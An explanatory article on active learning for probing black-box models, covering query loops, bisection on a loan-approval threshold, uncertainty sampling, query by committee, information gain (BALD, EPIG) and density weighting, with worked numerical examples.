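# Active learning for probing black-box models: choosing which inputs to query

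## What does it mean to learn a model's behaviour by querying it?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses the examples it learns from. Ordinary supervised learning starts with a fixed set of inputs, each paired with its correct output, or label. An active learner starts with few or no labels, requests the label of one input, and uses the answer to choose the next input. People usually use active learning because labels are slow or expensive to obtain. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the example of speech recognition, where a trained linguist can take ten minutes to label one minute of audio word by word.

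The same method can help an investigator find out how an existing model behaves. Suppose a bank's credit model runs on a vendor's server. The investigator can send it applications and see the decisions, but cannot inspect its code or parameters, so the model is a *black box*. A *query* is one input together with the answer it receives, and the *query budget* is the number of queries the investigator can make. The *oracle* is whatever answers the queries, which according to *Hitting the Target* (2021) may be a person, a robot or another model. The investigator uses the queries to fit a *surrogate*, a simpler model that predicts or describes the black box.

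The formal study of learning by queries owes much to the computer scientist Dana Angluin, whose *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) considers a learner facing an unknown set. In a *membership query*, the learner names one element and an oracle answers whether it belongs to the set. In one of Angluin's examples, the set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second, so the learner asks whether one particular hand beats another. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a description of the whole set, and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample. Sending one input to a black-box model and reading its decision amounts to a membership query. An ordinary prediction service does not support equivalence queries, because it accepts inputs and not descriptions of itself.

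### The query loop

Most methods of active learning share one procedure:

1. Send a few seed queries, at random or by hand, so that there is something to fit.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the answers so far.
3. Assemble a *candidate pool*, the inputs that could come next, and score each with an *acquisition function*. The score may reflect how poorly the surrogate can predict the answer, how typical the input is, or both.
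4. Send the highest-scoring candidate to the black box.
5. Refit the surrogate with the new answer and score the candidates again. Stop when the budget runs out or the surrogate no longer changes.

*Active Learning for Directed Exploration of Complex Systems* (Burl and Wang, 2009) presents a loop of this kind for slow physics simulations. Trying *k* settings of each of *d* input parameters takes *k*<sup>*d*</sup> runs. One of their simulations took a day of processor time per run, so trying ten settings of each of six parameters would take a million days. Burl and Wang treated the simulator as a black box and added a "grading script" that turns its raw output into +1 for a desired outcome and −1 for anything else. In their toy problem, the input is four coefficients of a controller meant to balance a stick on a moving cart, and the surrogate learns which coefficients keep the stick upright.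 Anyone probing a language model also needs a grader, since the raw output is text and the question is usually whether the text has some property.

### A loan threshold, with numbers

Suppose a model approves every application above some income threshold and refuses every application below it. The threshold lies between 0 and 100,000, and the investigator wants to narrow it to an interval no wider than 100. The surrogate is the interval that still contains the threshold, and its prediction is least certain at the midpoint. Querying the midpoint halves the interval whatever the answer. Ten queries are enough, because 100,000 / 2<sup>10</sup> is about 98. If the threshold is 41,300, the queries go as follows, with incomes rounded.

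| Query | Income sent | Answer | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | approve | 0 to 50,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | refuse | 25,000 to 50,000 |
| 3 | 37,500 | refuse | 37,500 to 50,000 |
| 4 | 43,750 | approve | 37,500 to 43,750 |
| 5 | 40,625 | refuse | 40,625 to 43,750 |
| 6 | 42,188 | approve | 40,625 to 42,188 |
| 7 | 41,406 | approve | 40,625 to 41,406 |
| 8 | 41,016 | refuse | 41,016 to 41,406 |
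| 9 | 41,211 | refuse | 41,211 to 41,406 |
| 10 | 41,309 | approve | 41,211 to 41,309 |

If the investigator instead draws incomes uniformly at random, this is a form of *passive sampling*, because earlier answers don't affect the choice. With *n* such queries, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is on average about 1/(*n*+1) of the range away, so the expected gap between them is about 2/(*n*+1) of the range. An expected gap of 100 in a range of 100,000 therefore requires about 2,000 queries. Even then, about two runs in five leave a wider gap, and being 95% sure of a gap of 100 or less requires about 4,700 queries.

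Part of the saving comes from even spacing alone. A plain grid, with one query at every multiple of 100, takes 999 queries, half as many as random sampling. The rest of the drop, from 999 to 10, comes from letting each answer decide the next query. This saving grows with the precision wanted. To the nearest 10, bisection needs 14 queries and random sampling about 20,000. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) gives the general form of this example. Reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels, while binary search over the same points needs only the logarithm of that number.

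This result assumes that there is a single threshold and that the answers contain no noise. Suppose the model also refuses incomes between 70,000 and 72,000. Bisection gets an approval at 50,000 and never queries a higher income, so it misses this band, whereas about 40 of 2,000 random queries would fall inside it. Noise can also make bisection fail. If the first answer is wrongly "refuse", bisection discards the half that contains the threshold, every later answer is "approve", and the search converges on a wrong threshold just above 50,000.

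An investigator can test the surrogate before trusting it. Angluin replaced the equivalence query with random checks: draw inputs from some distribution, compare the surrogate's answers with the oracle's, and treat any disagreement as a counterexample to learn from. If the *i*-th round of checking uses at least

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

inputs, then the chance of ever accepting a surrogate that is wrong on a fraction ε or more of that distribution is at most δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first round takes 369 queries. That is far more than the ten it took to find the threshold, but on evenly spread incomes those checks would almost certainly expose the band at 70,000.

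Some problems do not allow a saving this large. Dasgupta places *m* points on a circle and uses a straight line to divide the positive points from the negative ones. A line that misses the circle makes every point negative, and a line that cuts off one point makes all but that one negative. To tell these cases apart, the learner must query all *m* points. If every possible division is equally likely, the average number of queries is only on the order of log *m*. Angluin considers a set that contains a single unknown string of *n* bits. In the worst case, each membership query rules out only one string, so the learner needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 queries, more than a million for 20 bits. Finding the one secret input on which a model behaves abnormally is the same problem, and choosing queries cleverly does not help unless the learner already knows something about the secret.

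### Selecting from a pool and composing new inputs

In *pool-based* active learning, the candidates are inputs that already exist, such as last year's loan applications, and the algorithm ranks them. In *query synthesis*, the algorithm creates its own inputs. Bisection is a form of query synthesis because it can test an income of 41,406 even if no real applicant earns that amount. Freund, Seung and colleagues observed in 1992 that early theory mostly used query synthesis.

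Dasgupta gives two reasons for preferring a pool. Composed inputs can confuse a human labeller, and because they do not come from the distribution of real inputs, what the learner gets from them may be of limited use on real inputs. The distribution also matters in the loan model. If a third of all applicants earn between 41,211 and 41,309, the surrogate still cannot reliably predict a third of the decisions, even though that interval is only 98 wide.

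Composing inputs is more flexible than selecting them from a pool, and can be quicker. *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2019) concerns attacks on models that classify brain recordings. It favours composition partly because building one informative input directly takes less computation than scoring every input in a large pool. Many methods combine elements of both approaches. In *Uncertainty-Driven Black-Box Test Data Generation*, Walkinshaw and Fraser (2016) used the active learning loop to test software, composing inputs but then choosing among them as they would from a pool. In each round they generated a fresh set of random inputs of the right type, had a group of surrogates predict the program's output for each one, and ran the program on the input for which the predictions differed most.

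### A model in place of a human labeller

In 1990 Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, tested a method that learns a neural network by composing queries, which another network answered. Baum had proved that the method worked for networks of up to four hidden units, and in the tests it learned far more complicated functions. Standard training on random examples did badly on the larger problems. After 150 hours of computing, the networks it produced accounted for only 90% of their training data.

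Two years later the same researchers used people as the oracle to label handwritten characters, and the attempt failed. Settles reports that many of the composed images showed no recognisable symbol, only artificial hybrids of several characters. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a blur midway between a "5" and a "7", to which people gave very inconsistent answers. Such queries are to be expected, because a learner looking for the boundary between two classes will compose inputs on that boundary, where people are least consistent.

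A model returns an output for any input in the right format, including a blurred image or a loan applicant aged nine with forty years of employment. For this reason, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, took query synthesis as the right description of someone copying a model through its public interface. The output for the nine-year-old shows how the model behaves, but perhaps only in a region where no real applicant will ever fall, and a learner without information about which inputs are typical can use up its queries there.

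Models may also return a confidence score with each decision. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared commercial prediction services, Google's and Microsoft's returned these scores with their neural networks' classifications. One score can provide as much information as many yes-or-no answers. If the loan model were a logistic regression on income alone and returned its exact probability of approval, two queries at different incomes would be enough to calculate both of its parameters and, from them, the threshold.

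If errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the learner can repeat a query and take the majority answer. Repetition doesn't help when errors are what Angluin and colleagues call *persistent*, meaning that the same query always brings the same answer. A classifier with fixed parameters gives the same output, or very nearly, every time it receives the same input. A language model that samples its words at random does not, but it comes close once the investigator turns the randomness off and holds the other settings fixed.

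Studying a model's behaviour also changes what counts as a labelling error. A human labeller can give the wrong label, but when the model itself is the object of study, its output is the correct label by definition, even if the decision is a bad one. Errors can then enter only if a grader reads the output and misjudges it. Queries to a model also usually cost little, often a small fraction of a cent, so reducing their number may not justify as much effort as reducing the number of labels needed from human experts.

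### Four aims

Which queries are worth sending depends on what the investigator wants to know. Suppose the credit model now uses postcode, debts and years of employment as well as income.

A refused applicant may want to know the *reasons for one decision*. The useful inputs are then variations on that application, with slightly more income or slightly less debt, and the surrogate only has to be accurate for inputs close to it.

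A regulator may ask about the *influence of a feature*, such as whether postcode affects the outcome. The natural queries are pairs made up of a real application and the same application with a different postcode. The investigator can measure how often or how far the output changes within these pairs without being able to predict either output alone.

Someone who has to rely on the model, or replace it, may want a *map of its whole behaviour*. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994) takes advantage of how little effort it takes to query a trained network. Their later algorithm TREPAN, from *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), grows a decision tree that imitates a network. An ordinary tree learner has few training examples left near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generates more inputs that satisfy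 all the conditions on the path to the current node, uses the network to classify them, and considers at least 1,000 examples before each split. On four data sets, trees with at most 15 internal nodes gave the same answer as the network on 86% to 96% of test examples. Craven and Shavlik call this agreement *fidelity*, to distinguish it from accuracy, which compares the tree with the true labels.

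An auditor may want a *fact about a population of inputs*, such as the share of applicants the model refuses or the difference in that share between men and women. The answer then depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the model. Even when income is the only feature and the auditor knows the threshold to within 98, the refusal rate depends on what share of applicants earn less than the threshold, which the auditor can't learn by querying the model.

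## How does uncertainty sampling choose the next query?

Uncertainty sampling runs the query loop with an acquisition function that depends only on how poorly the surrogate can predict each answer. The name comes from *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994), where the task was to sort news headlines by topic. Even the most common of the ten topics covered only about one headline in 200. If a topic covers one headline in 1,000 and people can label 500, a random sample will usually contain none from that topic.

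Lewis and Gale started from three headlines on a topic and fitted a classifier that estimated the probability that each other headline was on that topic. They then looked up the labels of four headlines, two with probabilities just above 0.5 and two just below, refitted the classifier, and repeated this 249 times. Splitting each batch this way meant that copies of a single headline could fill at most half of it. In the best case, the method cut the number of labels needed to reach a given level of effectiveness by a factor of 500.

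### Least confidence, margin and entropy

With two possible answers, the most uncertain candidate is the one whose probability is closest to 0.5. With three or more, there are several ways to rank the candidates. Suppose the loan model can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a human officer, and let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub> be the surrogate's probabilities for these outcomes, from highest to lowest.

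- *Least confidence* is 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>, the surrogate's own estimate of the chance that its best guess is wrong. The investigator queries the candidate with the highest value.
- *Margin* is *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>, the gap between the two most probable answers. Here the lowest value wins.
- *Entropy* is −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>, measured in bits. It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally probable, and the highest value wins.

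These scores can disagree, as they do for the two applicants below.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Score selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | |
| Least confidence | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Margin | 0 | 0.1 | A |
| Entropy | 1.00 bits | 1.57 bits | B |

For applicant A, the surrogate assigns zero probability to one outcome and equal probability to the other two. For applicant B, all three outcomes remain possible, but one is slightly more likely than the others. Margin suits an investigator who only needs the surrogate to predict the right decision, because it selects the inputs whose top two outcomes are closest in probability. Entropy is a better fit if the probabilities also have to be accurate. With two possible answers, all three scores rank the inputs the same way.

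Some surrogates do not output probabilities. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) describes two other ways to measure their uncertainty. One is to measure the candidate's distance from the surrogate's decision boundary. The other is to change the candidate slightly and check whether the surrogate's prediction changes. Neither uses up queries to the black box, because both run only on the surrogate.

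A surrogate's probabilities can also be badly wrong. A logistic regression fitted to ten answers outputs a probability for every possible input, even those far from any the investigator has tried. Lewis and Gale acknowledged that a single classifier underestimates the true uncertainty. Bisection missed the band of refusals at 70,000 for the same reason. A surrogate with a single threshold near 41,300 assigns approval there a probability close to 1, so none of the three scores would lead the investigator to query an income in the band.

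### Disagreement within a committee

One remedy is to fit several surrogates to the same answers and query where their predictions differ. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed this in 1992 as *query by committee*. Lewis and Gale describe the algorithm as drawing two classifiers at random from all those that fit every answer so far, and querying an input only if the two disagree about it.

In the loan example, after an approval at 50,000 and a refusal at 25,000, any threshold between those incomes fits the answers. If a fraction *u* of that range lies below some income, two thresholds drawn at random from the range give different predictions for that income with probability 2*u*(1 − *u*). This probability is 50% at 37,500 and 18% at 27,500. It is highest at the midpoint, so always querying the income where it is highest is the same as bisection.

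Freund and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions the error of query by committee falls exponentially with the number of queries. These assumptions include noise-free answers and the existence of a perfect classifier, and Lewis and Gale doubted that real tasks meet them. A black box with fixed parameters usually gives noise-free answers, but the second assumption is harder to satisfy because a surrogate simple enough to read will seldom reproduce a large model exactly.

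Larger committees need a measure of disagreement. *Vote entropy* applies the entropy formula to the share of the committee that predicts each answer. Another measure calculates how far each member's probabilities diverge from the committee's average, then averages the result over the members.

There are also several ways to form the committee. Walkinshaw and Fraser used genetic programming, which evolves a population of candidate programs, and used that population as the committee. They tested this approach on eight functions from two software libraries, and it detected more deliberately planted faults on average than random testing. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues point to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Repeating the prediction with different parts switched off produces a committee from a single trained network.

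### Predictive variance and information gain

Often the black box returns a number, such as a risk score, and the investigator can then rank candidates by *predictive variance*, the spread of the values that the surrogate considers plausible. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, start from a standard decomposition of a learner's expected squared error at one input:

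expected error = noise + bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

Noise is the scatter among answers to the same input. Bias is the error that remains because the surrogate has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the surrogate had learned from different answers. Cohn and colleagues assumed that the bias was negligible and chose the query that they expected to most reduce the average variance over a set of reference inputs. That is not always the input with the highest variance, because an answer at one input also improves predictions at others.

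MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, instead asked how informative a measurement is likely to be. Let θ be the surrogate's unknown parameters, *D* the queries so far, and *y* the answer to a candidate *x*. With H for entropy and E for an average, the *expected information gain* is

H(θ | *D*) − E<sub>y</sub>[H(θ | *D*, *x*, *y*)]

This is the current entropy of the parameters minus the entropy that the investigator expects after the answer. Calculating it directly means updating the surrogate once for every candidate and every possible answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using the symmetry of information. The answer carries exactly as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the answer, so the gain also equals

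H(*y* | *x*, *D*) − E<sub>θ</sub>[H(*y* | *x*, θ)]

The first term is the ordinary entropy score. The second is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if we knew the parameters. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Its score is high when plausible versions of the surrogate each make confident predictions that conflict with one another. If the committee's members are drawn at random from the plausible parameters, their average divergence from the committee's mean prediction is an estimate of the BALD score.

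Learning about the parameters does not always improve the predictions that matter. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that BALD ignores how often each input occurs, so it can query inputs with little relevance to prediction.

### Missing knowledge and noise

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too few answers, so more queries reduce it. They don't reduce *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the answers themselves. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) argue in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* that querying inputs because their answers are noisy only records variation that no surrogate can remove.

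Plain entropy does not distinguish uncertainty about the model from noise in its outputs. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which entropy-based learners kept querying points near the decision boundary or in the noisiest regions. BALD subtracts the part of the entropy that comes from noise, which does not change the ranking of inputs when the noise is the same for all of them.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters in practice for language models. A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it picks each next word. At zero it always picks the most probable word, and at higher settings the same prompt can produce different replies. Suppose a grader records whether each reply is a refusal. At a non-zero temperature, every prompt has some probability *q* of producing a refusal. Uncertainty about *q* is epistemic, and the randomness that remains in the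 next reply when *q* is known is aleatoric.

The table follows one prompt that the model refuses half the time. It assumes all values of *q* were equally probable before the first reply.

| Replies so far | Refusals | Entropy of the next reply | Expected information about *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 bits | 0.279 bits |
| 20 | 10 | 1.00 bits | 0.032 bits |
| 100 | 50 | 1.00 bits | 0.007 bits |

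An investigator who ranks prompts by entropy would still give this prompt the top score after 100 replies. If they ranked by information gain, they would have switched to less familiar prompts long before then.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the noise, but it also changes what the investigator is measuring. A model that refuses a prompt 40% of the time at its normal setting may never refuse it at zero. To learn how the model behaves at its normal setting, the investigator has to estimate *q* there, and an estimate from 100 replies to one prompt has a standard error of up to five percentage points. If the reply is a single word and the service returns word probabilities, one query gives *q* directly.

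### The surrogate's uncertainty or the black box's?

In ordinary active learning, the model being trained also supplies the uncertainty scores. Probing a black box involves two models, the black box itself and the surrogate trained to imitate it, and both may output probabilities. The surrogate's uncertainty indicates what the investigator has yet to learn about the black box. A near-even score from the black box indicates only that the input is close to a decision boundary, which the investigator may already have mapped.

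Two exact probabilities are enough to reconstruct the logistic loan model discussed earlier. After that, the black box still returns 0.5 for an applicant at the threshold, but querying that applicant would add nothing because the surrogate already predicts the value exactly. The black box can also be confident where the surrogate should be uncertain. For example, it might return 0.99 for a nine-year-old with forty years of employment, while a surrogate fitted only to realistic adult applicants has no sound basis for a prediction.

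The score also arrives too late to help choose the query that produces it, because the black box returns it as part of the answer. If the aim is to trace the boundary, such scores can still help to choose the next input nearby. US-LIME, a method for explaining individual decisions, deliberately selects inputs close to the boundary.

Training a surrogate on the black box's scores can reintroduce the same confusion. If the surrogate correctly learns that the black box returns 0.5 for an applicant, it also outputs 0.5. Least confidence, margin and entropy then rate that applicant as maximally uncertain, even though the surrogate's prediction is perfect. A committee avoids this error because its members don't disagree when they all predict 0.5.

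### When the answers do not affect the choice

Linear surrogates are popular for describing black boxes because people can read their coefficients directly. With a linear surrogate, however, uncertainty sampling may choose the same queries regardless of the black box's answers.

Let *z* be a vector of feature values and φ a vector of unknown coefficients. The surrogate assumes that the black box's answer is *z*<sup>T</sup>φ plus random noise. Each past query has a weight, and a higher weight means less noise. Before any queries, the coefficients have independent normal distributions centred on zero, with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, which is also the noise variance of a query with weight 1. Let *Z* hold one past query per row, *W* the weights on its diagonal, and *y* the answers. Chugh and colleagues give the standard result for the updated surrogate:

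V = (Z<sup>T</sup>WZ + I)<sup>−1</sup>

φ̂ = VZ<sup>T</sup>W*y*

Here φ̂ is the best estimate of the coefficients, and σ<sup>2</sup>V is their covariance, which describes how uncertain they still are. The answers *y* appear in φ̂ but not in V.

The predictive variance at a new candidate *z* is proportional to

(1 + *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*) *s*<sup>2</sup>

The ranking of candidates depends only on *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*, which does not contain the answers. The factor *s*<sup>2</sup> grows when the surrogate fits the answers badly, but it is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. BayesLIME, another explanation method, uses this variance to choose its queries.

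Expected information gain gives the same ranking when all candidates have weight 1. A new query *z* changes V<sup>−1</sup> to V<sup>−1</sup> + *zz*<sup>T</sup>, which multiplies its determinant by 1 + *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*. If the noise level is known, the entropy of the coefficients therefore falls by ½ log(1 + *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*), whatever the answer is. If the weights differ, the score becomes the candidate's weight times *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*, the rule Chugh and colleagues use in their method, EAGLE.

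For example, if a surrogate has two features, V is the identity matrix before any queries, so every candidate of length 1 scores 1. After the query (1, 0), V has ½ and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the candidate (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6<sup>2</sup> × ½ + 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 1 = 0.82.

| Candidate | Before any query | After (1, 0) | After (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
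| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

If the black box returns 0 for the query (1, 0), the estimated coefficient of the first feature is 0. If it returns 10, the estimate is 5 and the predictive variance is larger by the same factor at all three candidates, so the next query is (0, 1) in both cases.

The investigator could therefore write down every query before sending any of them. Statisticians call this *optimal experimental design*, and Cohn and colleagues took their methods from this field. The investigator can then send the whole list at once, without waiting for replies. The answers are still needed to estimate the coefficients, and they can help decide when to stop, because *s*<sup>2</sup> affects the width of the error bars.

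The black box's answers cannot redirect the search. If one answer differs wildly from the surrogate's prediction, a person would probably try similar inputs next, but the score directs no extra queries there. MacKay warns in his abstract that his information criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, and suggests that this may be their main weakness. For a linear surrogate, the assumption is that the black box is linear over the inputs in question.

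Rubens, Sheinman and colleagues (2011), in *Active Learning in Black-Box Settings*, show where an answer has its effect. (In their work the black box is the learner, and not the oracle.) When a linear learner receives the answer *y* to a query *z*, its coefficients change by

V*z* (*y* − *z*<sup>T</sup>φ̂) / (1 + *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*)

where V is the matrix before the new query, with a slightly different starting value in their version. The term in the first brackets is the prediction error, which the investigator cannot see before choosing. If the surrogate's own forecast supplies the expected squared error, that expectation is proportional to (1 + *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*)*s*<sup>2</sup>, and earlier answers again have no effect on the ranking. Rubens and colleagues instead treated every possible answer as equally probable. That keeps the current prediction in the score, so earlier answers do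 influence the next query even though the surrogate is linear.

### Surrogates that respond to answers

With most classifiers, the choice of the next query depends on the answers so far. The Gaussian process classifier that Houlsby and colleagues used estimates a hidden score for each input and converts it into a probability. If two candidates have equally uncertain hidden scores, with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a BALD score of 0.28 bits to a candidate whose estimated hidden score is 0, which is the decision boundary, and 0.12 bits to one whose estimate is 2. The answers determine where the boundary lies, and therefore which candidate is queried first. Bisection also adapts its queries because the answers show where the boundary lies.

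Decision trees respond to the answers because the answers determine where the tree splits. For neural networks, Cohn and colleagues give a variance formula from MacKay that closely resembles *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*, but replaces *z* with the gradient of the prediction with respect to the network's weights. That gradient is *z* in a linear model, but in a neural network it depends on the current weights, which depend on the answers. *A Survey on Deep Active Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a network's internal features also change during learning, so the learner has to recalculate the similarities between inputs in every round. With fixed features, it can calculate them once in advance.

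Gaussian process regression fits a smooth curve to numerical answers. With its settings fixed, its predictive variance depends only on the inputs, as in the linear case. The variance also depends on the answers if the investigator uses them to learn the *length scales*, which control how quickly the output can vary along each feature. If the answers show that the risk score changes sharply with income, the length scale for income shrinks, and the predictive variance rises for incomes between those already tried.

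Learning the noise level has a similar effect if the noise can differ between inputs. The locally weighted regression that Cohn and colleagues studied estimates the noise from answers near the point of interest, so its variance is higher where neighbouring answers are erratic. Estimating a single noise level for all inputs would not change a linear surrogate's ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

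Before running a sequential search, an investigator can test whether the answers to earlier queries affect which input any given surrogate selects next. After the seed queries, the investigator shuffles the answers among the inputs, refits the surrogate and scores the same candidate pool again. If the ranking stays the same after several shuffles, the answers are probably not affecting the choice, and the investigator can send the remaining queries in one batch.

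## Why weight queries by density, and by which density?

Uncertainty scores don't measure how common or relevant an input is, so the most uncertain candidate is often an outlier whose answer may be of little help in predicting the inputs that matter. Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, illustrate this with a linear classifier and two unlabelled points, one exactly on the decision boundary but far from all other points, and one slightly off the boundary in a dense cluster. Uncertainty sampling queries the isolated point, although labelling the clustered point would help to classify many more inputs.

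The problem is worse for an investigator who composes inputs, because no pool limits how unusual they can be. With a linear surrogate, the score *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z* grows with the square of the distance from the origin, so a candidate ten times as far out scores 100 times as high. An investigator probing the credit model would start with applicants who earn millions. These queries would be excellent if the model were linear, because two distant points determine the slope of a line more precisely than two close ones. But the model may treat an income of ten million quite differently from ordinary incomes, and the surrogate would then apply the wrong slope to everyone else.

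Bickford Smith and colleagues tested BALD, the information-gain score, on a binary classification problem with two features and a pool of 100,000 inputs. It did far worse than random selection. Its accuracy also fell as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more extreme inputs and BALD selected them.

### Information density

Settles and Craven's remedy is to multiply each candidate's uncertainty by how typical it is. Their *information density* score is

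uncertainty(*x*) × [(1/*U*) Σ<sub>u</sub> sim(*x*, *x*<sub>u</sub>)]<sup>β</sup>

The bracketed term is the average similarity between the candidate and the *U* inputs in the pool. The exponent β controls how much typicality counts. At β = 0, the score reduces to the one used in plain uncertainty sampling.

Suppose one candidate is the nine-year-old with forty years of employment and another is an ordinary applicant near the income threshold. The child has a surrogate entropy of 1.0 bit and an average similarity to the pool of 0.2, while the ordinary applicant has an entropy of 0.6 bits and an average similarity of 0.5.

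| | Child | Ordinary applicant | Score selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Child |
| β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Ordinary applicant |
| β = 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Ordinary applicant |

The chosen query changes at a β of about 0.56. The formula doesn't determine the right value of β, and Settles and Craven set it to 1 arbitrarily.

They compared fifteen selection strategies on eight collections of text in which the learner had to mark items such as names of people or genes. Each strategy chose up to 150 texts and was scored by the area under its learning curve, out of a maximum of 150. Information density had the highest average, 92.2, compared with 91.4 for the same entropy score without the density factor and 83.1 for random selection. Most of the gain over random selection therefore came from uncertainty. The density factor improved the result on six of the eight collections, by at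 most 3.1 points, and slightly worsened it on the other two.

The average similarity is highest in the middle of the largest cluster of inputs and stays high no matter how many queries the investigator has already sent there, so only the uncertainty factor can move the search elsewhere. *DUAL* (2025) reports a similar result for text summarisation, where a density-based rule consistently picked the fewest outliers but also a less diverse set of texts.

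The formula also assumes that the pool represents the inputs of interest. If the investigator generated the candidates, similarity to the pool measures only how typical an input is of the generator's output. The investigator should then measure similarity to a separate reference set, such as last year's real applications.

A density weight can change which input is queried next, even with a linear surrogate, whose queries do not depend on the answers. In the two-feature example, the candidates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) scored 0.5, 1 and 0.82 after the query (1, 0). Suppose their density weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.9, and that the weights affect the choice of query but not the fit.

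| Candidate | Uncertainty | Density weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

With the density weight, the next query is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). After the investigator sends it, *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z* is 0.45 at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.65 at (0, 1), whereas querying (0, 1) would have left both at 0.5. The weight slightly improves accuracy on the more typical input but reduces it by more on the less typical one.

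### Expected predictive information gain

Multiplying by density favors typical inputs, but an unusual input can also help to predict common ones, because it may share the features that determine their labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues make this objection to discarding low-density inputs in advance. They add that density is a poor guide to which inputs are unrepresentative when inputs have many dimensions, as images and texts do.

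Their alternative, *expected predictive information gain* or EPIG, requires a *target distribution*, the distribution of inputs on which the surrogate has to predict well. Let *x*′ be an input drawn from it and *y*′ the unknown answer there. For a candidate *x* with answer *y*,

EPIG(*x*) = E<sub>x′</sub> E<sub>y</sub>[H(*y*′ | *x*′, *D*) − H(*y*′ | *x*′, *D*, *x*, *y*)]

The mean marginal information gain of a query is the current uncertainty about a random target's answer, *y*′, minus the uncertainty expected after the query. MacKay introduced it under that name in 1992, as *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) notes. BALD has the same form, with the surrogate's parameters in place of *y*′.

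When predictions follow normal distributions, the formula becomes short. In the version that *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) uses, EPIG is equal to the average over targets of

−½ log(1 − ρ<sup>2</sup>)

where ρ is the correlation, according to the current surrogate, between the answer at the candidate and the answer at the target. For the linear surrogate,

ρ<sup>2</sup> = (*z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*′)<sup>2</sup> / [(1 + *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*)(1 + *z*′<sup>T</sup>V*z*′)]

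The table gives the scores in bits after the query (1, 0), for three different targets.

| Candidate | Target (1, 0) | Target (0, 1) | Target (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

If (0.6, 0.8) is the only target, a density weight would give (0, 1) a score of zero. EPIG gives it 0.14 bits, nearly as much as it gives the target, because its answer helps to estimate a coefficient used in the target's prediction. For a mixture of targets, the investigator averages the columns. If all three targets are equally common, (0, 1) has the highest average by a small margin. If they occur in the proportions 1 to 0.5 to 0.9, (0.6, 0.8) does, also by a small margin.

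In EPIG, the surrogate determines which inputs are related. A linear surrogate treats every input as related to every other, however far apart they are. Before any queries, the candidate (10, 0) scores 0.49 bits for the target (1, 0), while the target itself scores 0.21. An investigator using a linear surrogate therefore still has to limit how extreme the candidates can be. A Gaussian process with a short length scale treats distant inputs as almost unrelated, so candidates far from the target score close to zero.

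The investigator needs samples from the target distribution but does not have to query them. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention cases where privacy or commercial secrecy prevents labelling. For example, a bank that cannot send its customers' records to an outside vendor could use those records as target samples on its own computers and send the vendor only invented applications.

In the tests by Bickford Smith and colleagues, EPIG matched or beat BALD throughout. Its advantage was largest when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits, because most of the pool was then irrelevant. It also did well when they had no separate target samples and drew the targets from the pool.

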